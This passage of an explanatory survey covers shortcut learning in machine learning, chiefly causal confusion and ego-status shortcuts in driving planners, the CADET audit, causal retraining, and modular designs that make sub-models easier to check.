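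A repair can fail even when researchers have correctly identified an artifact the network uses, because the network may represent the artifact in several ways or the researchers may have chosen an unsuitable layer. Changing the activations also can't teach a network signs of disease that it never learned. The skin-lesion network still scored 27 percentage points lower with the dark border than without it. It may have retained part of the shortcut, or the border may have hidden useful parts of the picture.

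## Finding false cues in driving models that imitate people

Unlike a chest X-ray model, a driving model affects its own future inputs, because its actions determine where the car will be when the cameras take the next image. A shortcut that works almost perfectly on recordings of human drivers can therefore fail as soon as the model takes control, even on the same road with the same cameras.

### The brake light on the dashboard

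In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. The first model learns to brake when the light is on, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians. Both match the recordings closely, but only the second drives well. The first model's mistake is known as *causal confusion*, which means treating something that merely accompanies the driver's action, in this case an effect of braking, as the reason for it.

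The wrong rule can look very accurate on recorded driving. Suppose a one-minute recording has 600 frames, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and in the first frame afterwards, when it is still on. It is right in the other 598 frames, or 99.7% of the recording. But when the model drives, nobody else presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the model never brakes.

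A causal graph shows where the link comes from:

```
earlier scene and action  -->  brake light now
earlier scene and action  -->  pedestrian ahead now  -->  driver's action now
```

The earlier situation is the confounder, as the hospital was for the X-ray marker. The link between earlier and current actions holds in every recording of a human driver, including those that developers hold back for testing, but it no longer holds when the model takes over, because the earlier actions are then the model's own.

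The driver may also have responded to something missing from the recording. For example, a driver might slow down after hearing a siren, and a model trained without sound could learn to slow down for whatever else was in view. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) studies imitation when such information is missing.

To test whether networks make this mistake, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of several standard control tasks. In the video game Pong, they showed the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. With this clue, the network predicted the expert's held-out actions better but scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, networks with the clue either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it or never caught up.

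They also cite an experiment in which another team trained driving models in a nearly photorealistic video game, with and without the car's past positions as an input:

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The model with more information was better at predicting what a human would do but did worse on all three measures of driving, though the numbers of interventions and collisions varied a lot.

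De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as a remedy. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. Then they either let versions with different subsets act and use the results to estimate which inputs help, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree. Letting models that may be flawed act is practical in a simulator but dangerous in traffic. The method also needs the input divided into separate factors, such as "brake light" and "pedestrian", but camera images don't come divided that way.

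### Stopped cars that stay stopped

A car's speed can mislead a model in the same way as the brake light. At ten frames per second, a car that waits 30 seconds at a red light provides about 300 examples in which a stopped car should stay stopped and only one in which it should start moving. A model can learn from these examples to stay stopped whenever its speed is zero.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports this "inertia problem" in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers counted the drives that ended because the car stopped and never moved again. The problem became more prominent as they added training data, as we would expect if the extra recordings contain the same regularity.

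*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts a failure as inertia if the car had been still for eight seconds when time ran out. It notes that the movement of other vehicles can prompt a stalled model to set off. A test on busy streets may therefore miss a problem that appears on empty ones. In the same study, training the model to predict explicitly whether the car should stop or go greatly reduced the stalls but left a few, some of them at traffic lights.

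A related shortcut, the "copycat problem", appears when a model receives several past observations and learns to repeat its previous action. Removing the speed input doesn't prevent this, because a sequence of images also shows how the car has been moving.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper from November, says that each such problem has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The general remedy, which is expensive, is to keep asking an expert what to do in the situations the model gets into. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about the cause, and that some attribute the failures to feedback, in which a model's own actions lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

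### Planners that work without cameras

The best-known shortcut in recent driving research is *ego status*, the car's own speed, acceleration and steering state. It became prominent because of how researchers compared planners, the models that choose a car's path.

Researchers mostly used an *open-loop test*. The planner receives a moment from a recorded human drive and proposes a path for the next three seconds. The researchers measure the distance between the planned positions and the human driver's, called the L2 error, and check whether the planned path would hit another road user. The plan doesn't affect what happens next, so the test never puts the planner in a situation caused by its own mistakes.

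Zhai, Feng and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu built a planner called AD-MLP that receives 21 numbers and no images (*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, 2023). Twelve numbers give the car's position and heading in four recent frames, six give its velocity and acceleration, and three encode a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. On nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore, AD-MLP's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. AD-MLP's collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three cases out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues called their model "an impractical toy" and presented the result as a criticism of the test.

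The command reveals part of the answer. Following common practice, the researchers set it to "left" or "right" if the human driver moved more than two metres to that side during the next three seconds. Adding the command reduced AD-MLP's error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres. VAD also received a command, so the command doesn't explain why the simple planner did so well, but the drop in error shows how much it helped.

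Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that AD-MLP also used the car's past positions, which the competing planners did not. They removed the past positions and called the resulting planner Ego-MLP. They compared it with VAD and UniAD, another well-known camera-based planner, and added a measure of how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road.

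| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, no ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

On the first two measures, adding cameras barely improved a planner that already had ego status. Cameras did help on the new measure, where Ego-MLP, which has no cameras, left the road more often than UniAD or VAD with ego status.

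#### Why the test rewarded this

The drives in nuScenes are mostly easy. Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of the data as driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually the right plan. A rule that always continues as before (last row of the table) had a smaller error than either camera-based planner without ego status.

The car's motion also reflects what the human driver has noticed. If the driver has seen a red light, the car is already slowing down, and a planner can keep slowing down without detecting the light. This cue is always available in an open-loop test, because the speed was recorded while a human was driving and watching the road.

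Averaging over so many easy scenes can even make useful information look harmful. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise the road layout as well, its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, and its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. But its collision rate during turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, and its plans crossed the road edge less often overall. Turns made up only 13% of the test scenes, so a developer who looked only at average error and overall collision rate would have removed the road-layout training.

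Adding another measure helps, but a planner can also score well on it without driving well. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still. Its rate of crossing the road edge fell to 1.23%, half the normal rate, because a stationary car can't leave the road. In UniAD, an optional final step that steers the path away from other road users cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

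#### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues also changed VAD's inputs. They replaced all the camera images with blanks, as in the medical tests that removed the image. VAD could no longer detect any objects or road markings, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they halved the speed input and left the images alone, the error rose to 3.19 metres. With a false speed of 100 metres per second (360 km/h), the error reached 208 metres.

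The blank images are better evidence of a shortcut than the wrong speeds, because a moderately wrong speed would mislead even a planner that made full use of the cameras. A good planner needs to know the car's speed, since a car can't stop instantly. Ego status becomes a shortcut when it replaces information about the road, unlike a metal token on an X-ray, which a model should never use.

Even so, collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% with the blank images, and road-edge crossings rose from 2.47% to 3.71%. VAD was therefore using its cameras in some scenes, though this barely showed in the average error.

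### Letting the model drive

In a *closed-loop test*, run in a simulator or on the road, the model's actions change its next inputs. A planner that merely continues the car's motion no longer has a human driver to correct that motion.

*DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that recreates real traffic scenes in a simulator, tested five planners, including AD-MLP. AD-MLP succeeded in only 1% of its drives. It also had the largest open-loop error of the five on these scenes, which include a wider range of manoeuvres than nuScenes. More difficult recordings can therefore expose this shortcut even in an open-loop test.

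Other benchmarks have tried to remove the advantage of ego status. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes how NAVSIM discards scenes that a car could handle by continuing at constant velocity. NAVSIM then runs a short simulation and scores the plan on progress, comfort and compliance with the rules, although other road users don't react to the car. On this benchmark, a planner with only ego status is no longer competitive with planners that use sensors. Bench2Drive goes further by testing planners in 44 types of interactive scenario in the CARLA simulator.

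Simulation results also suggest that the training method determines whether ego status helps. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares planners on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates driving from recorded traffic and on which higher scores are better.

| Planner and training | Without ego status | With ego status |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, imitation | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer, imitation | 61.25 | 54.76 |
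| Small network, trial and error in simulation | 78.79 | 90.38 |

Ego status made both imitators worse but raised the third planner's score by more than 11 points. The third planner trains in simulation, where its own actions affect what happens next, so following a rule such as "a stopped car stays stopped" would lower its score during training. It uses the same kind of small network as the first planner, so the network's design is unlikely to explain the difference.

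You can't tell from a low closed-loop score which cue misled the planner, or whether a shortcut caused the failure, because the test procedure may be at fault. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines Bench2Drive, which gives each planner a target point to drive towards. These points can differ considerably in distance and spacing from those in a planner's training data, so a planner may do badly because its instructions are unfamiliar. The study also found that an apparent conflict between driving well and driving comfortably disappeared when it compared planners at the same speed.

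A simulator may also differ from real roads in ways that affect test results. The carmaker Xiaomi tested six versions of its driving model in a simulator and in real vehicles (*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, 2026). For dangerous lane changes and late braking, the six versions ranked in the same order in the simulator as on the road, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in absolute value. This is encouraging, but with only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.09 to 0.98. The company gives these two behaviours as examples, so the agreement may be weaker for others.

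### Auditing a finished planner

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out, without retraining a trained planner, which objects it relies on. The method works on planners that represent each detected object separately inside the network, with an estimated position, speed and type. It removes one object at a time and compares the change in the plan with a calculation of whether that object could physically matter.

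#### The score

The first step measures influence. The computer runs the planner with and without object *i* and calculates the distance rᵢ between the two plans. It then divides by the largest such distance in the scene:

Iᵢ = rᵢ / max rⱼ.

The most influential object gets a value of 1. A high value alone doesn't indicate a shortcut, because a planner should respond strongly to a car braking in front of it.

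The second step estimates physical relevance:

ρᵢ = c × max(π, τ) × ω.

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists, π is how much the object or its predicted path overlaps the lane ahead, and τ is the urgency of a possible collision. The weight ω can make pedestrians and cyclists count for more. The urgency τ is 1 − TTC/T, with a minimum of 0, where TTC is the time to collision and T is a chosen limit. If T is 10 seconds, an object the car would hit in 2 seconds has an urgency of 0.8.

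The third quantity, σ, measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets how much this variation counts. The final score is

score = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ).

A gate then sets the score to zero if ρ is at least 0.6, and the audit flags any object that scores above 0.5. Here is the calculation for a car ahead and a mailbox beside the road. The values of I and ρ are the averages for vehicles in or entering the lane and for mailboxes in the researchers' own benchmark. For illustration, λ is 1 and σ is 0.1.

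| | Car ahead | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Influence I | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Physical relevance ρ | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| I × (1 − ρ) | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Multiplied by 1 + λσ = 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| After the gate | 0 | 0.87 |
| Flagged | No | Yes |

The planner responds about equally to both objects, so their influence on it alone could not distinguish them. The physical calculation doesn't depend on how often drivers in the training data slowed down near mailboxes, so a consistent coincidence in those data can't bias it.

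#### A planner with known shortcuts

Guo and colleagues tested the audit on an artificial planner whose shortcuts they had built in, much as SpurBreast planted artifacts in breast scans. The planner brakes for genuine hazards, for mailboxes in all weather, and for billboards only in sunshine. They ran it on 400 simple simulated scenes and compared four ways of flagging the mailboxes and billboards it relied on. In the table, precision is the share of flagged objects that were shortcuts, and recall is the share of shortcuts that the method flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

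| What the method uses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence and physical relevance (CADET) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physical relevance alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Variation between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Checking only an object's influence on the planner also flags real hazards, and checking only its physical relevance flags trees that the planner ignores. Checking for variation between conditions can't detect the mailbox shortcut, because it works the same way in all weather. CADET's F1 score stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers added errors to the objects' positions, speeds and confidence values, but it fell to 0.61 for a planner that relied only weakly on its shortcuts.

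The test favours CADET in one respect, because the planted shortcuts are stationary objects, usually well outside the lane, which the physical calculation treats as irrelevant. The benchmark includes a few harder cases, such as mailboxes near the lane and vehicles cutting in, and most of CADET's mistakes on objects with strong influence occurred in these cases.

The researchers also found that an obvious way to test repairs is circular. If a repair hides every object with a low ρ, and the test then deletes those same objects, the plan can't change, so the repair gets a perfect score whether or not it fixed anything. So to test repairs, they inserted a new irrelevant object instead. Hiding the objects CADET had flagged raised the planner's stability on this test from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means the new object has no effect. Hiding everything with a low ρ scored 0.99, but it removed 67% of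 all objects, compared with 13% for CADET.

#### A real planner

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a publicly available camera-based planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. On average, removing a physically relevant object changed the plan 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one, so the planner mostly responded to relevant objects.

They also report that the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as the average relevant object (0.046), and take this as evidence of occasional severe reliance on shortcuts. But this compares a maximum with an average. The audit covered about 50 objects per frame, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of several dozen small effects will be well above their average even if they are only noise. Comparing it with the most influential relevant object would have been fairer.

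The number of flags is also hard to interpret, because the audit divides each object's influence by the largest in the scene. If the most influential object has a ρ near 0, its score is about 1, and the audit flags it however little it changes the plan. In a scene with no relevant objects, CADET will therefore always flag at least one, so the average of 1.63 flags per frame doesn't measure how much the planner relies on shortcuts.

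When the researchers hid the flagged objects, the average open-loop error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0% to 0.08%. They conclude that these standard measures can't detect a change in what a planner relies on. The earlier results for ego status support that conclusion, but this experiment adds little evidence for it. Hiding the objects hardly changed SparseDrive's plans, so even a good measure of driving quality might have stayed about the same.

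#### What the geometry overlooks

CADET can audit only the objects that the planner's own detector finds. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no object to remove and no score to calculate. An uncertain detection can also lead CADET to flag a correct response as a shortcut. Suppose a pedestrian is standing directly in the car's path in fog, and the detector's confidence is 0.3. With no extra weight for pedestrians, ρ is at most 0.3, too low for the gate to protect. If the planner responds strongly, with an influence of 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is high enough to be flagged.

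The calculation also uses only objects' positions and motion. A child standing still at the kerb, watching a ball in the road, has no predicted path across the lane and no predicted time to collision, so ρ is 0. When a careful planner slows down for the child, CADET mistakenly flags the child. A parked car with someone about to open a door would cause the same mistake. Guo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their benchmark, where the audit sometimes flagged slow, distant vehicles that were about to cut in.

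These mistakes matter most if a car acts on the audit's results automatically. The researchers propose hiding flagged objects while the planner is running, which could remove the child or the pedestrian in the fog from the planner's input. It would be safer to have an engineer examine the flagged scenes.

Many shortcuts also lie outside the audit's scope. CADET removes objects one at a time and leaves ego status unchanged, so it can't detect reliance on ego status, the best-documented shortcut in driving. It would miss reliance on a building that the detector doesn't report as an object. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss shortcuts in which a planner relies slightly on each of many objects, and they plan to extend the audit to closed-loop tests.

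The third part of the score had no effect in the main benchmark or on SparseDrive, because a single frame doesn't show how an object's influence varies between conditions. The researchers tested it separately on 2,000 artificial cases, half of which were shortcuts. Half of those shortcuts varied with the conditions and involved objects that seemed physically plausible. The audit found 19% of these without the third part and 77% with it, so an audit of single frames will probably miss many shortcuts of this kind.

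### Retraining the planner

An alternative is to change how the planner learns. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, retrain a small version of VAD with added components that are meant to remove misleading associations. They use a standard formula from causal statistics called *backdoor adjustment*:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

The left side is the probability of action Y if someone deliberately set the scene feature S instead of observing it. The right side calculates this by considering each value of the confounder Z separately and weighting it by how common that value is overall.

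Suppose half of all driving is on residential streets. Drivers slow down in 40% of frames there and 10% elsewhere, whether or not a mailbox is visible. Mailboxes appear in 80% of residential frames and 10% of the others. In the raw data, drivers slow down in 37% of frames with a mailbox and 15% of frames without one, so a model could learn to brake for mailboxes. The formula removes this false link by giving the same rate with or without a mailbox, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.

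Nobody has a complete list of the confounders in real recordings, so Tang and colleagues use a substitute. They run an existing planner on the training data and group its internal representations into 19 typical patterns: ten for objects, three for road layouts and six for the behaviour of other road users. The new components estimate how much of each representation these patterns can predict and subtract part of it. The method can work only to the extent that the 19 patterns capture the real confounders. A pattern may also contain information that the planner should use.

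On nuScenes, retraining reduced the average error from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. In turns, where continuing as before is a poor strategy, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 19.4%, still far below the 48.6% that another recent planner reached.

In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier system, AdaptiveAD, that separates the information instead. One branch of the network receives the scene without ego status, and another receives a view that includes it. A third component combines their proposals. The researchers acknowledge that some information about the car's motion could still reach the first branch during training, because that branch learns partly by copying features from the second. They argue from the network's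 design that the amount is negligible.

Both teams tested their planners with false speeds, and the table gives the average error on nuScenes:

| Planner | True speed | Speed set to zero | Speed set to 360 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-tiny | 0.74 m | 6.94 m | 18.31 m |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 m | 4.80 m | 6.01 m |
| VAD | 0.61 m | 5.54 m | 14.93 m |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 m | 4.08 m | 5.06 m |

With the speed set to zero, the errors of all four planners grew about ninefold. CausalVAD and AdaptiveAD still had smaller errors than the two standard planners, mainly because they started with smaller ones. With the impossible speed, the standard planners' errors grew about 25-fold, and those of CausalVAD and AdaptiveAD about 11-fold. Both methods therefore seem to reduce reliance on ego status, but they do not come close to removing it.

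### Reasons given in words

Some newer driving models describe the scene and give reasons in words before they choose an action. Developers hope this will make the models respond to the real causes of danger. The November study *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested one form of this, called *counterfactual reasoning*. Oh and Lee trained five open vision-language models on videos of accidents and ordinary driving. One version of each model had to explain what would have prevented the accident before deciding whether to stop, slow down or keep the same speed. The other went directly from a description of the scene to the decision.

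The explanations made the models more cautious. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, improved from 22% to 46% correct in videos where it should have stopped, but fell from 59% to 45% where it should have kept its speed. In normal videos without accidents, it wrongly stopped or slowed down in 69% of cases, compared with 25% for the version without explanations. Further training with rewards for good answers did not remove the difference.

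A more cautious model could still be responding to the right things. To check, Oh and Lee hid parts of the videos from before each collision and counted how often the decision changed. These are the results for the same model before the reward training:

| What the researchers hid | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The object that caused the accident | 46% | 52% |
| Other objects | 46% | 55% |
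| Parts of the background | 46% | 52% |

People who did the same task changed their decisions mostly when the cause was hidden, but the model changed its decision about equally often whatever the researchers hid, with or without the explanations. That it did so this often when only the background was hidden suggests that its decisions were generally unstable, which would make a preference for the real cause harder to detect. Still, the experiment gave no sign that the explanations directed the model towards the cause of the accident.

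Alarming words don't fully explain the caution either. When Oh and Lee added text to the normal videos, the version that gave explanations falsely stopped or slowed down more often after harmless text (79%) than after text about hazards (72%). It seems to have become more sensitive to added text in general. The study covered only models with one to seven billion parameters, so larger models or ones built specifically for driving may behave differently.

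Oh and Lee also compared models trained to plan paths in ordinary traffic, with and without counterfactual reasoning. In scenes where the human driver moved at least half a metre to one side, the model without counterfactual reasoning planned such a movement 18.9% of the time, and the model with it only 5.6%. Most recorded paths in nuScenes are nearly straight, so a model that rarely turns can still have a low average error. Oh and Lee suggest that this could explain why earlier studies found that counterfactual reasoning improved driving scores.

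## Why sub-models with known purposes may be easier to check

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a patient's age, but this finding is hard to judge because nobody decided beforehand what those activations should contain. When developers build a system from modules, they decide what information should be present at at least some points in the system and can compare what they find there with what they intended.

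### The argument in four steps

A pneumonia detector could be built from two modules. A lung module receives the X-ray and classifies each of six lung zones as cloudy or not. A diagnosis module receives only those six results and predicts whether the patient has pneumonia.

1. **The lung module has correct answers of its own.** Radiologists can mark the cloudy zones on any X-ray, even if nobody knows the patient's diagnosis.
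2. **Developers can test each module separately.** They can compare the lung module's reports with radiologists' marks at a new hospital. They can test the diagnosis module without any images, by giving it reports for which they know the right verdict.
3. **The report shows where an error arose.** If the system misses a case of pneumonia and the report lists a cloudy zone as clear, the lung module made a mistake. If the report is right, the fault lies with the diagnosis module.
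4. **Few artifacts can reach the verdict.** The diagnosis module never receives the image, so a metal token can affect the verdict only by changing one of the six answers.

Engineers have long relied on this reasoning for ordinary software. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a tax program in which one component computes a person's income, another computes the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. The law determines what each component should produce, so an engineer can find a faulty one by checking whether its output is correct for its input. Fixing that component never makes the whole program less correct.

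Learned modules have no such rules. Kästner and colleagues point out that developers use machine learning because they can't write down the rule they want. Radiologists may disagree about whether a zone is cloudy, and developers expect even a good lung module to be wrong sometimes. The four steps can still help, but each is weaker than for tax software.

### How much can pass through an interface

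The fourth step can be made exact. Let M be the information that crosses the interface, A the artifact and Z the intended features. The *conditional mutual information* I(A; M | Z) is the amount, in bits, that M reveals about A to someone who already knows Z. If the output depends on the input only through M, then

I(A; output | Z) ≤ I(A; M | Z).

For someone who knows the intended features, the output can't reveal more about the artifact A than the interface M does. The system computes the output from M alone, so M and the output together reveal exactly as much about A as M does, and the output by itself can't reveal more than the two together.

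The condition "given Z" matters because an artifact and a disease often occur together. In the earlier example, the marker appeared on 95% of the images of sick patients and 5% of the others. If Z is the disease, a module that always reported the disease correctly would provide 0.71 bits of information about the marker, but nothing beyond what the disease already provides, so I(A; M | Z) would be 0. If the module reported the marker instead, I(A; M | Z) would be 0.29 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the marker that remains once the disease is known.

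An interface with k possible values can carry at most log₂ k bits. Six yes-or-no answers have 64 combinations, so they can carry up to six bits, but one bit is enough to signal whether a token is present. If the lung module called the top zone cloudy whenever it detected a token, the interface would pass on the artifact. Developers must still check for this, for example by adding a token to an X-ray and seeing whether the report changes. A narrow interface makes the check easier because developers have only six answers to compare.

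A single number can carry far more information, even though it may look like a narrower interface. Suppose the lung module reports the overall cloudiness as 0.7304. The 0.73 could be the cloudiness, and the final 04 could identify the hospital. A standard 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, and 17 bits are enough to give each of the 112,120 NIH X-rays its own code. Such a code can arise without anyone designing it. If the modules train together and the hospital helps to predict the label, training rewards any small adjustment to the number that lets the diagnosis module identify the hospital. Information that an interface carries but is not supposed to is called *leakage*. If the number ranges from 0 to 1, rounding it to one decimal place would leave 11 possible values, or at most 3.5 bits.

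The bound has other limits:

- It applies only if M includes everything the output depends on. If a driving planner receives a list of objects and also the car's speed, the list doesn't limit how much the plan depends on speed.
- If the artifact matches the disease perfectly in the data, I(A; M | Z) is 0 whatever the module has learned. This was the situation in the breast scans where the magnetic field strength always matched the label. Measuring leakage takes cases in which the artifact and the disease come apart.
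- Bits are an average over all patients. A marker that appears on one X-ray in 1,000 carries only 0.011 bits, so a system could misdiagnose every patient who has it and still satisfy a very strict bound.

### Modules that people name after training

Developers can assign each module a purpose before training and give it labels for that purpose, or they can let groups of neurons form during training and try to name them afterwards. The second approach needs no extra labels, which makes it attractive for very large models.

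*Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, a research proposal on the online forum LessWrong, would rely mainly on modules that emerge in training. It starts from an estimate that people can understand about 50,000 of a network's parameters (its internal settings) well enough to rebuild that part by hand, and supposes that this could rise to 500,000 within a couple of years. At 500,000 parameters per piece, a hypothetical model with 300 trillion parameters would consist of 600 million pieces, far too many to examine. The proposal aims for about 500,000 pieces, so the model would also have to shrink about a thousandfold. The pieces would exchange only limited information, and developers would accept a small loss of performance, which the proposal calls an "interpretability tax".

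To test whether they understood a piece, researchers would rebuild it, put their version into the network, and see whether the network could regain its performance after more training. This test is demanding, but the extra training could let the rest of the network compensate for a mistake in the rebuilt piece. The proposal includes no results on whether the approach works.

Experiments with smaller networks give reasons to doubt that a group of neurons with separate connections also has a separate job. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) found that trained networks often divide into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints* (2021) calls this kind of separation structural modularity and distinguishes it from functional modularity, in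 which the groups have separate jobs.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested whether strengthening the structural kind produces the functional kind. They measured the separation between clusters as

C = sum of squared connection strengths within clusters / sum of all squared connection strengths.

When they split a layer of an ordinary image classifier into two clusters, C was about 0.6, not much higher than the 0.5 expected from a random split. They then trained networks with an added reward for a high C, and switched clusters off to see what each one did. In an image classifier with four clusters, one cluster alone was enough to recognise trucks, and the network could not recognise them without it.

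Clusters in ordinary networks also specialised in particular labels, and the reward for separation did not make them specialise more. In a language model trained on chemistry problems, the researchers found hardly any specialisation with or without the reward. However, the ordinary image classifier needed 61% more parameters on average to recognise each label than the separated one did. Separation can therefore reduce how much an engineer has to examine without producing parts that have a clear purpose.

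The choice of clusters is also partly arbitrary. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, grouped neurons either by how they relate to the input or by how they relate to the output, and the resulting groups were largely different. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents an automatic way to screen a network for specialised groups, but notes that the method isn't designed to identify what a group does.

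#### Letting a gate divide the work

A *mixture of experts* has explicit modules from the start. It consists of several small networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes to the answer for a given input. Nobody specifies what each expert should specialise in.

*Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (Krishnamurthy and Watkins, 2021) examined how such systems divide their work. On a toy problem with six groups of points, two experts each took some of the groups, and an engineer could have traced an error to one expert or to the gate. On handwritten digits, the system was accurate, but the gate used only three of the five experts and sent most images to one of them. When the researchers mixed digits with pictures of clothes, one expert handled both sandals and the digit 4.

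They then divided the work themselves by training each of five experts on one pair of digits, such as 0 and 1, and training the gate afterwards. The gate learned to choose the right expert for each digit. When they kept this gate and trained new experts with it, the system made fewer errors than one whose gate had learned its own division. The work could therefore be divided in a way that people could understand without reducing accuracy, but joint training had not produced that division.

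Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, found the same pattern in about 20,000 models. They created artificial tasks whose answers were determined by two to 32 known rules, such as a particular weighted sum of two numbers. Systems with one module assigned to each rule usually performed best. Systems that had to learn how to divide the rules among modules during training were only slightly better than single networks. These learned divisions often left some modules unused and gave others several rules, and this got worse with more rules. Giving the switching mechanism only the identity of the current rule helped only a little.

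These tasks are much simpler than reading an X-ray. If training doesn't find a clean division in them, even when one exists and would improve performance, developers shouldn't expect it to find one in medical images.

### Traffic signs recognised in parts

In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues chose each sub-model's purpose before training it. They described 43 kinds of German traffic sign using concepts such as "round", "red border" and "number 5", and trained a separate network to detect each concept. A table lists which concepts each sign has. The system chooses the sign whose row in the table is closest to the networks' outputs.

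This design let the researchers find a weakness before they had trained anything. In the table, the "yield" sign was a white triangle with a red border. Most of the triangular warning signs had the same entries plus one symbol, such as a bicycle. If the network for that symbol missed it, the system would mistake the warning sign for "yield". Because the "yield" triangle points down and the others point up, the researchers replaced the concept "triangular" with one concept for each direction. This increased the number of differing entries from one to three. When they added random errors to the concepts, the system recognised "yield" signs considerably more reliably than before the change.

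Testing each module separately also showed which ones needed work. The modules' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without the concept, ranged from 83.3% for an arrow pointing down and left to 99.996% for the "stop" symbol. The researchers retrained four of the weaker modules with additional images from other countries and left the rest unchanged. The exclamation mark module, for example, improved from 91.1% to 95.5% on average. Retraining a single network for all the concepts would have required new images labeled for every concept.

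The four improved modules raised the accuracy of the whole system only from 97.66% to 97.83%. Some modules' scores varied by several percentage points between training runs, so part of this gain may be due to chance. Heidemann and colleagues acknowledge that traffic signs are an easy case, because designers have already defined which shapes, colours and symbols each sign has. They don't compare their system's accuracy with that of a single network, so the experiment doesn't show whether dividing the task among modules reduces accuracy.

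#### A module can learn its own artifact

The "stop" module had the highest score, but it may detect the sign's shape rather than the word. Of the 43 kinds of sign in the data, only the stop sign is octagonal, so the labels for "has the word stop" and "is octagonal" are the same for every kind. A network that detected only octagons would score just as well. Training the modules separately doesn't prevent this, because each one can still use the whole image.

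A module therefore needs the same tests as any other model, including external tests, subgroup tests and counterfactual edits, but its known purpose makes it clearer what the results should be. A sign's shape should not affect a module that reads the word, so an engineer can show it a blank octagon and expect the answer "no". The right response is debatable for a network that identifies whole signs, because the octagonal shape is evidence of a stop sign.

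### When a module doesn't do what its name says

Some systems, such as *neural module networks*, have modules with assigned purposes but no labels for what each one should produce. To decide whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of a pair of photographs, the network runs a small program that counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and compares the numbers. A module called "find" should select all the dogs, and one called "filter" should keep only the black ones.

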